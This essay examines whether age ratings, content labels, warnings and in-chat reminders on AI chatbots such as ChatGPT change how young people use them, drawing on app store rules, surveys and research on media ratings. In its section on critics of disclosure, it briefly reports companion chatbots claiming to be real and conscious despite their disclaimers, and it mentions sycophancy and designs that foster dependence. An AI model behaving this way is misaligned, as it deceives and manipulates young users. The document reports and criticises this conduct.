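# Whether safety ratings and warnings for AI products change how young people use them

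## The kinds of ratings and warnings, and how they are meant to work

Safety ratings and warnings are short public statements about who a media product is suitable for, what it contains or what harm it may do. American films have carried age ratings since 1968, and video games and television programmes followed in the 1990s. AI chatbots now carry the same kinds of label, along with some newer ones: risk ratings from outside testers, notices that the user is talking to a machine, and reminders to take a break. Companies, parents and legislators rely on these labels to keep children and teenagers safe. Researchers have studied the older labels for decades but have only begun to study the AI ones, mostly with adults.

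### One download, label by label

A 14-year-old in the United States who installs ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on an iPhone in the autumn of 2026 can see the following ratings and warnings before and during their first conversations.

- An age rating. The App Store's *ChatGPT* page gives 13+ "with content restrictions", which means that OpenAI itself controls access to material that would rate higher.
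- Ten content labels, further down the same page. Seven name things that appear infrequently, among them realistic violence, sexual content or nudity, and medical treatment information. The other three are for advertising, messaging, and health or wellness topics.
- Two notes on controls. The app has parental controls and some form of age assurance, a term for any method of estimating or checking a user's age beyond asking for it.
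- A privacy label. OpenAI may collect data on health, location and search history, among other things, and link them to the user.
- OpenAI's own minimum age of 13. According to eSafety's *ChatGPT*, an entry in the Australian online safety regulator's guide to apps, OpenAI then applies a version called ChatGPT for Teens to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom its system predicts to be under 18.
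- Messages during use. ChatGPT for Teens may show reminders to take a break, and a prompt to check images for private information before uploading them.

On an Android phone, the age rating would be Teen, as on Google Play's *ChatGPT* page. The harshest rating is in *ChatGPT for Teens*, where testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Neither app store shows that rating, so a teenager would have to go to the institute's website to see it.

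Nothing on the list prevents a 14-year-old from using the product. The age rating allows the download, and most of the other items are information that the teenager can scroll past.

### Six terms

| Term | Meaning | Example from entertainment | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age rating | A mark that states the youngest age for which the rater judges a product suitable | "M", for ages 17 and up, on a video game | 13+ on ChatGPT |
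| Content label | A mark that states what a product contains, without saying who should avoid it | "V" for violence beside a television rating | "Sexual Content or Nudity", infrequent, on ChatGPT |
| Warning | A message that a product may cause harm, or advice against using it | The seizure notice at the start of a video game | The notice, compulsory in California, that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
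| Risk rating | An outside tester's published judgement of how dangerous an AI product is for minors | No exact match; the nearest is an independent reviewer's age advice on a film | "Unacceptable" for ChatGPT |
| In-chat notice | A banner, pop-up or message shown during an AI conversation | No exact match; the nearest is a console game's suggestion to take a break | ChatGPT's break reminder |
| Disclosure | Any rule or practice that gives people information about a product and leaves the product itself unchanged | Published odds for a loot box, a purchase with random contents | ChatGPT's privacy label |

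A companion chatbot, in the table's third row, is an AI system built or used for a continuing, human-like social relationship with its user. A general assistant such as ChatGPT therefore counts as one when a lonely teenager treats it as a companion.

Disclosure is the broadest term and covers most of the others. A 13+ rating on an app's store page is only disclosure, but it becomes a restriction when the store stops a 12-year-old from downloading the app. Research on whether people heed information is then of little use for understanding the rating's effect.

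### Who assigns them

American television networks rate their own programmes under a voluntary industry scheme. They choose a rating from TV-Y, for all children, to TV-MA, for mature audiences, and can add letters for violence, sex, coarse language or suggestive dialogue. A board of parents run by the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, rates films. Its members watch the finished film and choose among G, PG, PG-13, R and NC-17. Cinemas turn away underage viewers as a matter of industry policy; no federal law requires it.

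The games industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in North America and Pan European Game Information (PEGI) in Europe. Because apps are too numerous for a panel to examine one by one, the boards take part in the International Age Rating Coalition, which turns a developer's answers to one questionnaire into a rating for each region. A board can change that rating after a review.

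Some governments rate products themselves or give ratings legal force. Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games, and the ads served on both* describes Australia's MA 15+ and R 18+ game classifications as legal restrictions, under which a shop may ask for proof of age. Brazil's Ministry of Justice issues official ratings, which Apple displays instead of its own.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, an outside tester, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched the teen version, and judged the replies. Both app stores, by contrast, start with what the developer tells them. The institute has therefore looked more closely than the stores at how the chatbot talks to a teenager, but it has no power over what either store displays.

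### How the app stores treat chatbots

Apple's *Age Ratings* explains how apps on the App Store are rated. The developer discloses the type and frequency of any sensitive content, Apple works out an age rating from that disclosure, and the developer may choose a higher one.

Apple's current age bands are 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ and 18+, though devices on older system versions still show 4+, 9+, 12+ and 17+. Under Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*, ChatGPT is rated 13+ because OpenAI answered "infrequent" for realistic violence, sexual content, references to alcohol or drugs, and medical information, each of which belongs in that band. If OpenAI had answered "frequent" for medical information, the app would be rated 16+, and "frequent" for any of the other three would make it 18+.

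The rating therefore depends on how often the developer says sensitive content appears. This is awkward even for games, though their makers know what they put in them. A chatbot has no fixed set of scenes to count, and how often it gives medical information depends on what people ask. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 57% of American AI users aged 9 to 17 had asked AI for information or advice about their health or body. When Apple revised the system in 2025, it told developers to count AI assistants and chatbots when estimating how often sensitive content appears, as quoted in PPC Land's *Apple updates App Store age ratings system with granular controls*.

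Letting users converse with a machine does not in itself raise an app's age rating on the App Store. Apple's "Messaging and Chat" label concerns users who talk to one another. The exception is virtual companions that engage users in sexual or romantic content. Apple announced in *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a news page that also covers rating changes, that developers must declare such companions from 16 November 2026. Apps that include them receive a rating of at least 18+, and every app on the store needs the declaration by 12 January 2027.

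The change is large for companion apps. PPC Land's *Deepsee buyers lose age ratings* reports an earlier count by the data firm Deepsee.io, in which 1,469 of 2,882 companion-app listings on the App Store (51%) were rated 12+ or lower. More than a third were rated 4+, including one called "ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend".

Regional authorities set the ratings on Google Play: ESRB for the Americas, PEGI for most of Europe, and separate bodies for Germany and Brazil. An American user sees Everyone, Everyone 10+, Teen, Mature or Adults Only, while a French user sees PEGI 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. Google cautions that the ratings describe how mature an app's content is, not whether the app was designed for a given age. PEGI also has an icon without a number, "Parental Guidance Recommended", for apps that have no predefined content to classify. PEGI's example is a streaming portal, but the description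 also fits chatbots well.

Google also keeps a short list of the kinds of apps that must block minors. *Age-Restricted Content and Functionality* lists real-money gambling and apps whose core purpose is dating, and Google has announced that it will add anonymous and random chat from 26 August 2026. Neither the list nor the announced addition includes AI companions.

### Four routes from a label to a change in behaviour

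A label can change what a young person does if the young person reads it, a parent acts on it, a shop or app store enforces it, or the company changes the product to earn a better label.

For a label to work by being read, a teenager has to notice it, understand it, believe that it applies, and then give up something that looked appealing a moment earlier. Some labels offer little even to a teenager who notices and understands them. A 14-year-old who reads ChatGPT's 13+ rating learns only that the app is allowed. In-chat notices depend almost entirely on the user reading and acting on them, and they appear when the user is already in the middle of the activity.

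Some tools let parents enforce age ratings. Apple ties its ratings to Screen Time, which lets parents block apps rated above a chosen age, and to Ask to Buy, which sends a child's download requests to a parent for approval. According to eSafety, parents can also set permitted hours in ChatGPT, limit age-inappropriate content and be notified if the system detects a risk of serious self-harm, though they cannot read the conversations. These controls depend on parents knowing that their child uses the product. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers and their parents, found that about half of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of the teenagers said they did.

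An enforced rating can work even if the young person never reads it. A cinema clerk can refuse to sell a 15-year-old a ticket to an R-rated film whether or not the customer has looked at the rating. In app stores, enforcement depends on the user's location. Google blocks users it has determined to be minors from acquiring 18+ apps in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Australia, Brazil and Singapore, but not in the United States.

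An app store can also restrict only the apps downloaded through it. ChatGPT runs in a web browser, and Common Sense Media notes that people can use it without signing up. In the same survey, 44% of the young AI users used AI on a school computer or tablet. Three quarters of those surveyed had seen AI summaries above search results, where no app rating applies.

Prompting companies to redesign their products is the least direct way for a rating to affect children, but it may have the largest effect. Since June 2026, PEGI has rated games on some design features as well as on content such as violence and fear. RPC's *PEGI updates age ratings and interactive risk criteria for video games* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the new thresholds. Games with paid random items are rated 16 by default. Games that reward players for logging in daily are rated at least 7, and those that penalise players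 for staying away are rated at least 12. Games that let players communicate but give them no way to block or report one another are rated 18.

A publisher that wants a 12 rating now has a commercial reason to remove loot boxes, and RPC expects that some developers may have to redesign their games. Apple's 18+ rating for romantic companions could similarly give chatbot makers a reason to remove romantic features. It could also tempt them to describe a flirtatious companion as something else, since the rating starts from their own declaration.

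Reading and parental action work only if the information reaches teenagers or their parents and they care about it. Enforcement and redesign change what a teenager can get even when nobody has looked at the label. An experiment that shows teenagers a label and records their reaction therefore tests only the effect of reading it, not the other three routes.

### How many young people use chatbots, and for what

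Most American teenagers now use chatbots. McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported on 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Of the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly.

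The minimum age of 13 is not keeping younger children out. In the institute's survey, 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, compared with 73% of 13-year-olds. Its author concludes that age gating does not seem to work. The figures don't show why, because the survey counts children the same way whether they entered a false birth year, used a browser without an account, or sat beside a parent.

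Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for companionship vary widely. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that nearly three quarters of 13- to 17-year-olds had used AI companions and half used them regularly. In McClain and colleagues' survey, only 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

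Much of the variation between surveys probably comes from differences in their questions. According to Michael Robb, who co-wrote the 2025 report on AI companions, its definition excluded homework helpers but included chatting about one's day, talking through feelings and role-playing with fictional characters, all of which a teenager can do with an ordinary assistant. The report's survey was also done before Character.AI, the companion platform most popular with teenagers, ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025.

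Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey is easier to interpret because its questions were about particular activities. Among AI users aged 9 to 17, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, which is roughly a third of everyone surveyed. Only 5% of the whole sample would go to a chatbot first with such a problem, though the share was 14% among those who often felt lonely. Respondents most often named ChatGPT as their main AI tool. Much of the emotional use that worries parents therefore probably takes place in a general assistant rated 13+, which a special rating for romantic companions does not cover.

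### What the studies measure

Studies of labels measure three things. Stated interest is how much a person says a product appeals to them, often on a scale from one to seven. Intention is what the person expects to do, such as download the app this week. Observed behaviour is what the person does, as recorded in a laboratory choice, a purchase record or a usage log. Interest is easier to measure than behaviour, so there can be many studies of interest but few of behaviour.

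Inferring use from appeal would be especially rash with chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a wider gap between use and enjoyment for AI than for any other screen medium in its survey, and only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". People who use a chatbot because an essay is due may well keep using it after a label has made it less appealing.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size, usually *d*. This is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations:

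*d* = (average with the label − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average. Imagine that teenagers without a break reminder spend 60 minutes a day with a chatbot on average, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and that a similar group with the reminder spends 52. Then *d* is (52 − 60) ÷ 40, or −0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, regardless of sign.

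A *d* of 0.2 is hard to see in any one person. If the times follow a bell curve, about 58% of the reminded group would fall below the other group's average, compared with 50% if the reminder had no effect. A study needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, so a null result from a hundred teenagers is weak evidence of no effect. Eight minutes a day per person would still be a large total across millions of users.

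The practical meaning of an effect size (*d*) also depends on the outcome being measured. On a seven-point interest scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a *d* of 0.2 is a difference of 0.3 points, and the formula doesn't convert that into downloads or minutes of use.

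## Four views of what a rating or warning achieves

Disagreements about safety labels are mostly about who responds to them: teenagers, parents, stores or companies. Four views are common, and many people hold more than one.

- Labels inform choice. Families differ, and information lets each one decide for itself.
- Labels backfire. They make a restricted product more attractive, or they hurt the person who reads them.
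- Labels work on companies and stores. They can protect children who never look at them.
- Labels leave the hazard in place. The product itself has to change.

### Labels inform choice

Jack Valenti created the American film ratings as head of what was then the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA). Valenti (2001), in *The film industry’s voluntary movie rating system, and why it has endured*, told a US Senate committee that parents differ, that children differ, and that only parents know how mature their own child is. Rating bodies still argue along these lines:

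1. Families have different values, and children of the same age differ in maturity.
2. Parents know their own child better than a rater, a company or an official does.
3. Parents don't have time to watch every film or try every app first.
4. A short, reliable label gives them the facts they need, and takes nothing away from families who decide differently.
5. Therefore labels lead to better decisions for each child than either silence or a single rule for everyone.

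Raters who accept this argument do not promise safety. In an interview, the Entertainment Software Association, the American games industry's trade body, asked ESRB president Patricia Vance how the board ensures that games are safe and appropriate for younger players. "ESRB doesn't do that!" Vance replied. The board's job is to inform parents about a game, and developers remain free to make the game they want. Film raters have a similar aim. The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), which rates American films, says on its *About Us* page that its raters begin by asking what they would want to know before letting their own child see the film.

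By this unusual standard, a label has worked if a mother reads that a game is rated M for violence and thinks about her 15-year-old, even if she then buys it. A study finding that teenagers play such games as much as before would therefore not refute the argument, although it would disappoint anyone who wanted the label to keep violent games away from them.

The industries that pay for ratings also have a reason to prefer them to laws. The MPAA's *G is for Golden* (2018), an anniversary history, describes the ratings as both a guide for parents and a tool to stave off censorship boards. The film board funds itself with the fees it charges to rate films. The games industry's trade association established ESRB in 1994, and Vance says protecting the industry from "unnecessary regulation" was part of the job's appeal. The premises may still be true, but a rating can serve the industry well whether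 or not it changes what any child watches or plays.

Common Sense Media, which is not a trade body, makes the same case about AI. Hendrix (2026) interviewed its head of AI, Bruce Reed, for *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Reed wants legal guardrails, but says that until they exist, parents and children need to know the risks so that they "can make a good judgment about what to do".

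Health warnings need a stronger argument, because a warning gives families a conclusion as well as facts. In June 2024, Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, called on Congress to require a warning on social media platforms. Murthy said the label would regularly remind parents and adolescents that social media "has not been proved safe" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). His precedent was the warning on cigarette packets. The case assumes that the product may harm young people, that families underestimate the danger, and that an official reminder will lead them to act differently.

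Psychologists disagreed about the first of those assumptions. In *Some child psychologists say U.S. surgeon general's call for social media warning*, Sternlicht (2024) reports that Emma Woodward of the Child Mind Institute thought a label would help caregivers see how risky the platforms are. Zach Rausch, lead researcher for the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, thought it would support parents who want to keep children off them. But Chris Ferguson of Stetson University said there was "really no good evidence" for Murthy's claims about harm. A health warning misleads people if the harm is not real. A content label avoids this dispute, since a "V" on a television programme is accurate if the programme is violent, whatever violence does to viewers.

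### Labels backfire

The psychologists Brad Bushman and Elly Konijn are the best-known holders of this view for entertainment. A 2009 paper that they wrote with two colleagues argues in its title that age and violent-content labels make video games "forbidden fruits for youth". Their explanation is reactance, the unpleasant state people enter when they feel that someone is threatening a freedom, which moves them to reassert it. Applied to a restrictive label, the argument is:

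1. Adolescents value the freedom to choose their own entertainment.
2. A 15-year-old who sees an "18" on a game feels that freedom under threat, and wants the game more.
3. The mark also shows which games have the strongest content, which is useful to anyone looking for it.
4. The mark alone does not prevent the 15-year-old from getting the game.
5. Therefore restrictive labels can draw young people towards the products that the labels are supposed to keep from them.

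Researchers call this rise in appeal the forbidden-fruit effect. The opposite is the tainted-fruit effect, in which a restrictive label makes a product less appealing, for instance because the child takes the label as a sign that the product is bad.

The argument applies only to labels that restrict. A 14-year-old can rebel against Apple's new 18+ rating for romantic companions, but not against ChatGPT's 13+ rating. The argument is also much weaker where a store refuses the sale, since a teenager can want a game more because of its rating and still not get it.

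For chatbots, the leading holders are Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University. In February 2026 they published an opinion paper about laws that make companion chatbots remind users that they are not human. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours, including the statement that the companion cannot feel human emotion. California's similar law focuses on minors. As Campos-Castillo explains in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, lawmakers expect people who remember that a chatbot is a machine to depend on it less. The two researchers disagree:

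1. People who feel close to a chatbot already know that it is not human, and become attached anyway.
2. Many confide in it because it is not human, and so will not judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them.
3. Confiding strengthens attachment.
4. Some users are isolated, and a reminder that their one source of support is not a person can make them feel more alone.
5. Therefore regular reminders may fail to reduce dependence, may increase it, and may distress the users most at risk.

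This harm comes from loneliness and has little to do with reactance, since nobody is forbidding the user anything they could defy. An experiment that found no forbidden-fruit effect for game ratings would therefore not count against Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, nor would a finding that a chatbot reminder did harm support Bushman and Konijn.

The first two premises are also hard to reconcile. If users already know that they are talking to a machine, a reminder gives them no new information, so it is unclear why they would confide more after reading it. The reminder would have to work by bringing that fact to mind at a particular moment, which is plausible but is a separate claim that needs its own test.

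According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, both researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and think the risk probably depends on the conversation. A reminder may do no harm during homework help but could hurt someone who has just described being lonely. They worry most that a reminder could prompt a suicidal user to try to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that appeared in the last message of a young person who died. One such message is a reason for caution about wording and timing, but it cannot show that reminders cause such deaths. The researchers call for studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them.

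Some people worry about bad warnings without opposing all warnings. Jacqueline Nesi, a psychologist at Brown University, agreed with Murthy that society could not wait for perfect information about social media, Sternlicht reports. But she worried that Murthy had not specified the label's wording or appearance, and that a poorly made one "could cause more harm".

### Labels work on companies and stores

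*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the fullest statement of this view, which it develops through the study of "targeted transparency". Under such a policy, a government compels companies or public services to publish standardised information in order to reduce a specific risk or improve a service, according to *Promise and Pitfalls of Targeted Transparency*, DemocracySpot's summary of a later paper by the same scholars. For example, *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes the American rule that menus must show calories as a way to enlist restaurants as well as diners against obesity. A restaurant that has to print "1,400 calories" beside a dish may shrink the portion, and then even a diner who ignores the number eats less.

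For products that children use, the argument goes:

1. A published rating turns a hidden feature of a product into a public fact that people can compare across products.
2. Somebody who matters to the company may act on it, such as a customer, a journalist, a campaign group or a store.
3. The company expects this and improves the product, or the store stops selling it to minors.
4. The improvement, or the refusal, affects children who never saw the rating.
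5. Therefore a rating can protect children even if none of them reads it.

The second premise can hold even if most parents pay no attention. According to a review of the book in The American Prospect, citizen groups and the press can use disclosed facts to publicise failures and push for improvement. A newspaper story about a bad rating might worry a company more than thousands of parents glancing at an app's store page.

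Fung and colleagues argue that disclosure can create incentives to improve if it is well designed and kept accurate. They examined eighteen policies, and Harvard's Ash Center summarises their verdict as "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". The published information is often incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people it is meant for, and companies look for loopholes.

The Youth AI Safety Institute applies the idea to chatbots. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the institute's launch in May 2026 and compared its work to independent crash tests, which show buyers which cars are safe, give carmakers a standard to meet and contribute to better designs. The institute also plans to release open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. A company could then find and fix a fault before anyone publishes a rating, so the tests might help even without bad publicity.

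Reed expects the companies to respond because safety helps sell products. Reed told Hendrix in their interview that executives can ignore parents, as some social media companies did, or recognise, as carmakers eventually did, that customers value safety. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, adds two more precedents. Deaths from children's clothes catching fire in the United States fell from one a week to two a year within a decade of federal testing of pajamas. Electrocutions by hairdryer fell from about 13 a year to one in seven years after Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body, toughened its standards.

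The car example fits the institute better than the sleepwear and hairdryer examples do, because the institute can only publish results. Reed describes its work as "evaluation, not regulation" and leaves enforcement to the states and the federal government. Federal law requires children's sleepwear to pass a flammability test before it can be sold, and according to Reed, hairdryers became safer after their standards became stricter. Those two examples support product requirements at least as much as they support published results.

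Film ratings offer some support for this view, although CARA's public handbook, *The Movie Rating System* (2010), calls it the "biggest misconception" that they exist for anything except informing parents. The handbook also explains that cinemas enforce the ratings and that many filmmakers re-edit a film to get a less restrictive rating. The scheme has therefore influenced what cinemas sell and what studios release, as well as informing parents.

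The Youth AI Safety Institute's independence is open to question because, as it acknowledges, some of its funders make products it tests. Its backers include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and wealthy individuals. Common Sense Media has other ties to OpenAI. The two organizations announced a partnership on AI guidelines and educational materials in January 2024, according to THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024). Two years later they jointly backed a ballot measure in California.

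The institute says it alone controls its standards and results, and it bars current employees of its funders from its advisory board. Its record so far does not suggest leniency towards OpenAI, since it gave ChatGPT its worst rating in October 2026 and called on the company to pause marketing the teen version. Outsiders will find it harder to judge the institute's choice of which products and dangers to test.

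### Labels leave the hazard in place

Critics of chatbot disclosure laws start from the product's behaviour. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by an American consumer advocacy group, blames companies' design choices for chatbots that pass themselves off as having human qualities. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, develop the legal side of the argument. Both are doctoral students at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg. Put together, the case is:

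1. A chatbot endangers young users through what it does, for instance by encouraging emotional dependence or giving harmful advice.
2. A notice on the screen does not change what it does.
3. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not stop people from responding to it as if it understood and cared.
4. The company can change the chatbot's behaviour far more easily than a child can resist it.
5. Therefore the law should require safer products, whatever it also requires by way of labels.

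The third premise describes what researchers call the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1966 chatbot whose users attributed feelings to it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo rely on much the same observation but draw a different conclusion, predicting that reminders will fail. Someone can believe a reminder is harmless and still think it useless against a companion designed to keep a lonely teenager talking.

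Frei and Sparzynski also point to a gap in the laws, many of which require disclosure only when a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Some lawyers argue that a product as familiar as ChatGPT is therefore exempt under the European Union's AI Act, and a user who builds a custom companion may receive no notice either. The laws may therefore not require disclosure in the relationships where the emotional risk is greatest. California's law is an exception because it protects minors even when the chatbot is obviously artificial.

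Their remedies include a legal duty to prevent harmful dependence, limits on rewards that arrive at unpredictable times, and systems that detect a crisis and refer the user to qualified people. They would keep age bans as a last resort and expand disclosure to explain that a companion cannot feel emotions or return affection.

A chatbot can contradict its own disclaimer. When Common Sense Media tested companion apps for *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), the characters routinely claimed to be real and conscious despite the disclaimers. Writers on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, doubt that the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to keep users from treating the system as a person.

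Labels may also mislead parents. In its October assessment, the Youth AI Safety Institute warned that parents might trust the teen version's safeguards too much, since they often failed in the institute's tests. A father who sees the word "Teens" and a list of protections may stop checking, which would leave his child worse off than if the product had offered no reassurance.

Some critics agree that disclosure fails but don't want new rules for products. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued against compulsory disclosure in general. Their argument supports the claim that labels do little, but the failure of labels doesn't settle whether the state should regulate the product, leave it to the market or do something else.

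### The position of ITIF

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors have long included technology companies, combines parts of several views. In ITIF's August 2026 report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Alex Ambrose advises legislators not to rely on warning labels. Ambrose writes that most users ignore them, that children do not always understand them, and that they will end up like the cookie banners people click away without reading.

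Ambrose opposes many of the changes others propose, even though this argument seems to support changing the product. The report rejects bans for minors, age checks for all users, legal time limits and laws against sycophancy (an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong). It also opposes compulsory break reminders, arguing that companies should decide whether and how often to show them.

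Ambrose's main alternative is to let parents set time limits, filter content and restrict flattering language, because a feature that harms one child may help another. Valenti argued from the same premise before the Senate, but he wanted to give parents information rather than settings. Ambrose's report also supports an optional "child flag" that a parent would set once on a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check and obey it.

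ITIF supports legally requiring companies to have protocols that refer suicidal children to crisis services and to disclose when a chatbot's answer contains paid content. Its report is therefore neither a general attack on disclosure nor an argument for strict regulation of chatbots.

### Which views are compatible

One label can inform parents and put pressure on a company at the same time, so those two views are compatible. Common Sense Media holds both, and it also wants the product to change. It recommends that nobody under 18 use companion apps and that developers do more to check users' ages than ask them. The California measure it backed with OpenAI would require age assurance and restrict simulated romance and emotional manipulation (Common Sense Media, 2026).

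Murthy, who now sits on Common Sense Media's board, proposed the warning label as only part of a solution. In his New York Times essay *Why I'm Calling for a Warning Label on Social Media Platforms* (2024), he gave priority to legislation, including restrictions on autoplay, push notifications and infinite scroll. The psychologist Jean Twenge likewise told Sternlicht that a label would be a "great first step" but also needed enforcement and regulation.

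A rating can also both inform parents and tempt children, because they are different readers. An "18" rating can help a mother decide and make her son more curious. Which effect matters more depends largely on which of them controls the download.

The backfire view conflicts more sharply with the hope that ratings will push companies to improve. If a restrictive rating attracts teenagers, and nothing stops them from getting the product, the company gains users and has less reason to improve. Ratings would then put pressure on companies only where stores enforce them, or where objections from parents, advertisers or journalists outweigh the extra demand.

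The remaining disagreements turn on six factual questions:

1. Do restrictive labels make children want a product more, less or neither? Bushman and Konijn's argument depends on the answer being "more".
2. Do parents notice ratings and act on them, and do their children then behave differently? Informed choice needs the first part, and anyone who expects labels to reduce harm needs the second as well.
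3. Do ratings describe products correctly? An inaccurate rating misinforms parents and rewards the wrong companies.
4. What do users do after a warning or reminder appears in the middle of a conversation? Lawmakers in New York and California expect less dependence, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear more dependence or distress.
5. Do companies redesign products, and do stores turn minors away, because of ratings? If they rarely do, the comparison with crash tests fails.
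6. How much danger remains once people have the information, and do disclosure laws make stronger safety rules more likely or take their place?

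## Do restrictive labels make children want the product more?

Restrictive labels can make a product slightly more appealing to older children and teenagers, especially boys, when they know little else about it. In the largest experiment that used realistic game and film covers, researchers found no such increase. Psychologists disagree about why labels sometimes increase a product's appeal. None of the experiments in this section tested an AI product, so any conclusion about chatbots is an inference.

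### Two explanations for the attraction

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. According to the theory, forbidding people to do something they felt free to do gives them an unpleasant feeling and makes the forbidden thing more attractive, and they can relieve the feeling by doing it.

Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, offer an explanation for why a restricted product looks more attractive. When an action serves one goal but damages another, people come to see it as an especially good way to reach the first. Ice cream that will ruin a diet therefore seems like more of a treat. By the same reasoning, a 15-year-old who knows their parents would object to an 18-rated game expects it to be more fun.

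In the rival explanation, children use the label as information rather than defying it. A boy who already likes violent games can use an "18" or a violence symbol to find one, just as he might use a picture on the box. Decock and Van Looy (2011), in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?*, call this the promising-fruit effect.

Both explanations predict that an "18" will attract a 15-year-old who likes violent games. They make different predictions in other situations:

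| Situation | Prediction from reactance | Prediction from information |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old sees a violence symbol with no age on it | Little change, because nobody has forbidden anything | More appeal, perhaps more than an "18" would add, because the symbol is more specific |
| A 20-year-old sees an "18" | No change, because the rating doesn't restrict a 20-year-old | More appeal |
| A 15-year-old sees an "18" on a cover that already shows bloodshed | More appeal | Little change, because the cover has given the same information |

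The violence symbol is a weaker test than it looks because a teenager may take it as a hint that adults disapprove. The 20-year-old has no restriction to resent, so that case is a better test.

The information on a label can also put people off. One player in the Australian study *Evidence that digital game players neglect age classification systems* found classifications helpful because the player disliked seeing much violence or nudity in games. A label that attracts some people and repels others can have an average effect near zero even if many people respond to it.

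### The 2003 meta-analysis

Brad Bushman and Joanne Cantor published the main summary of the older evidence, *Media ratings for violence and sex*, in 2003. It included a meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies of television, films, music and games. They reported no significant differences between these media. A positive *d* means that a restrictive label made the product more appealing.

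| Group | *d* | Chance that a random person shown the label wants the product more than a random person not shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 8 to 17 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Males | 0.25 | 57% |
| Females | about 0 | 50% |

The percentages follow from the effect sizes if people's interest forms a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The difference between two randomly chosen people then has a standard deviation √2 times as large as the difference between one person and the average. The chance is therefore:

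*P* = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

Φ stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For ages 8 to 17, 0.21 ÷ 1.414 is about 0.15, and 56% of the curve lies below that. (The 58% given earlier for a *d* of 0.2 compared individuals with the other group's average, which is why it was slightly higher.)

If we compared 100 pairs of children aged 8 to 17, in which one child had seen a restrictive label on a film and the other had not, the child who saw the label would want the film more in about 56 pairs. If the label had no effect, the figure would be 50.

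Restrictive labels made products less appealing to children under 8, more appealing from then until about 22, and less appealing again to older adults. IntroPsych's *Psychological reactance* describes an earlier toy experiment with a similar pattern. Allen and Allen (1974) had children rank five toys, forbade one of them, and asked for a new ranking about three minutes later. Preschoolers moved the forbidden toy down, while fourth graders, who are about 9 or 10, moved it up. Younger children may take an adult's ban as evidence that something is bad.

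Bushman and Cantor did not think that reactance fully explained their results. Labels that only describe content do not restrict anyone, yet they attracted young people just as age ratings did. The researchers suggested that ratings may also be "a convenient way to find" mature content. Reactance also does not easily explain why the attraction lasted until about age 22, since a 20-year-old can legally watch almost anything.

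The average for females is hard to interpret, because it could mean that girls ignore labels or that the labels attract some girls and repel others. Sneegas and Plank (1998), in *Gender differences in pre-adolescent reactance to age-categorized television advisory labels*, surveyed 203 American fourth and fifth graders. Boys were more likely than girls to prefer programmes rated above their age, and girls were more likely to prefer programmes rated suitable for their age. But girls also reported more parental rules about viewing, so their answers may partly reflect what their parents allowed. Children of both sexes were poor at telling the rating codes apart, and those who didn't understand a code had little reason to resent it.

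The meta-analysis has two main weaknesses. Most of its results came from people's statements of interest rather than from what they watched or bought, and few of the experiments included a group that saw no label.

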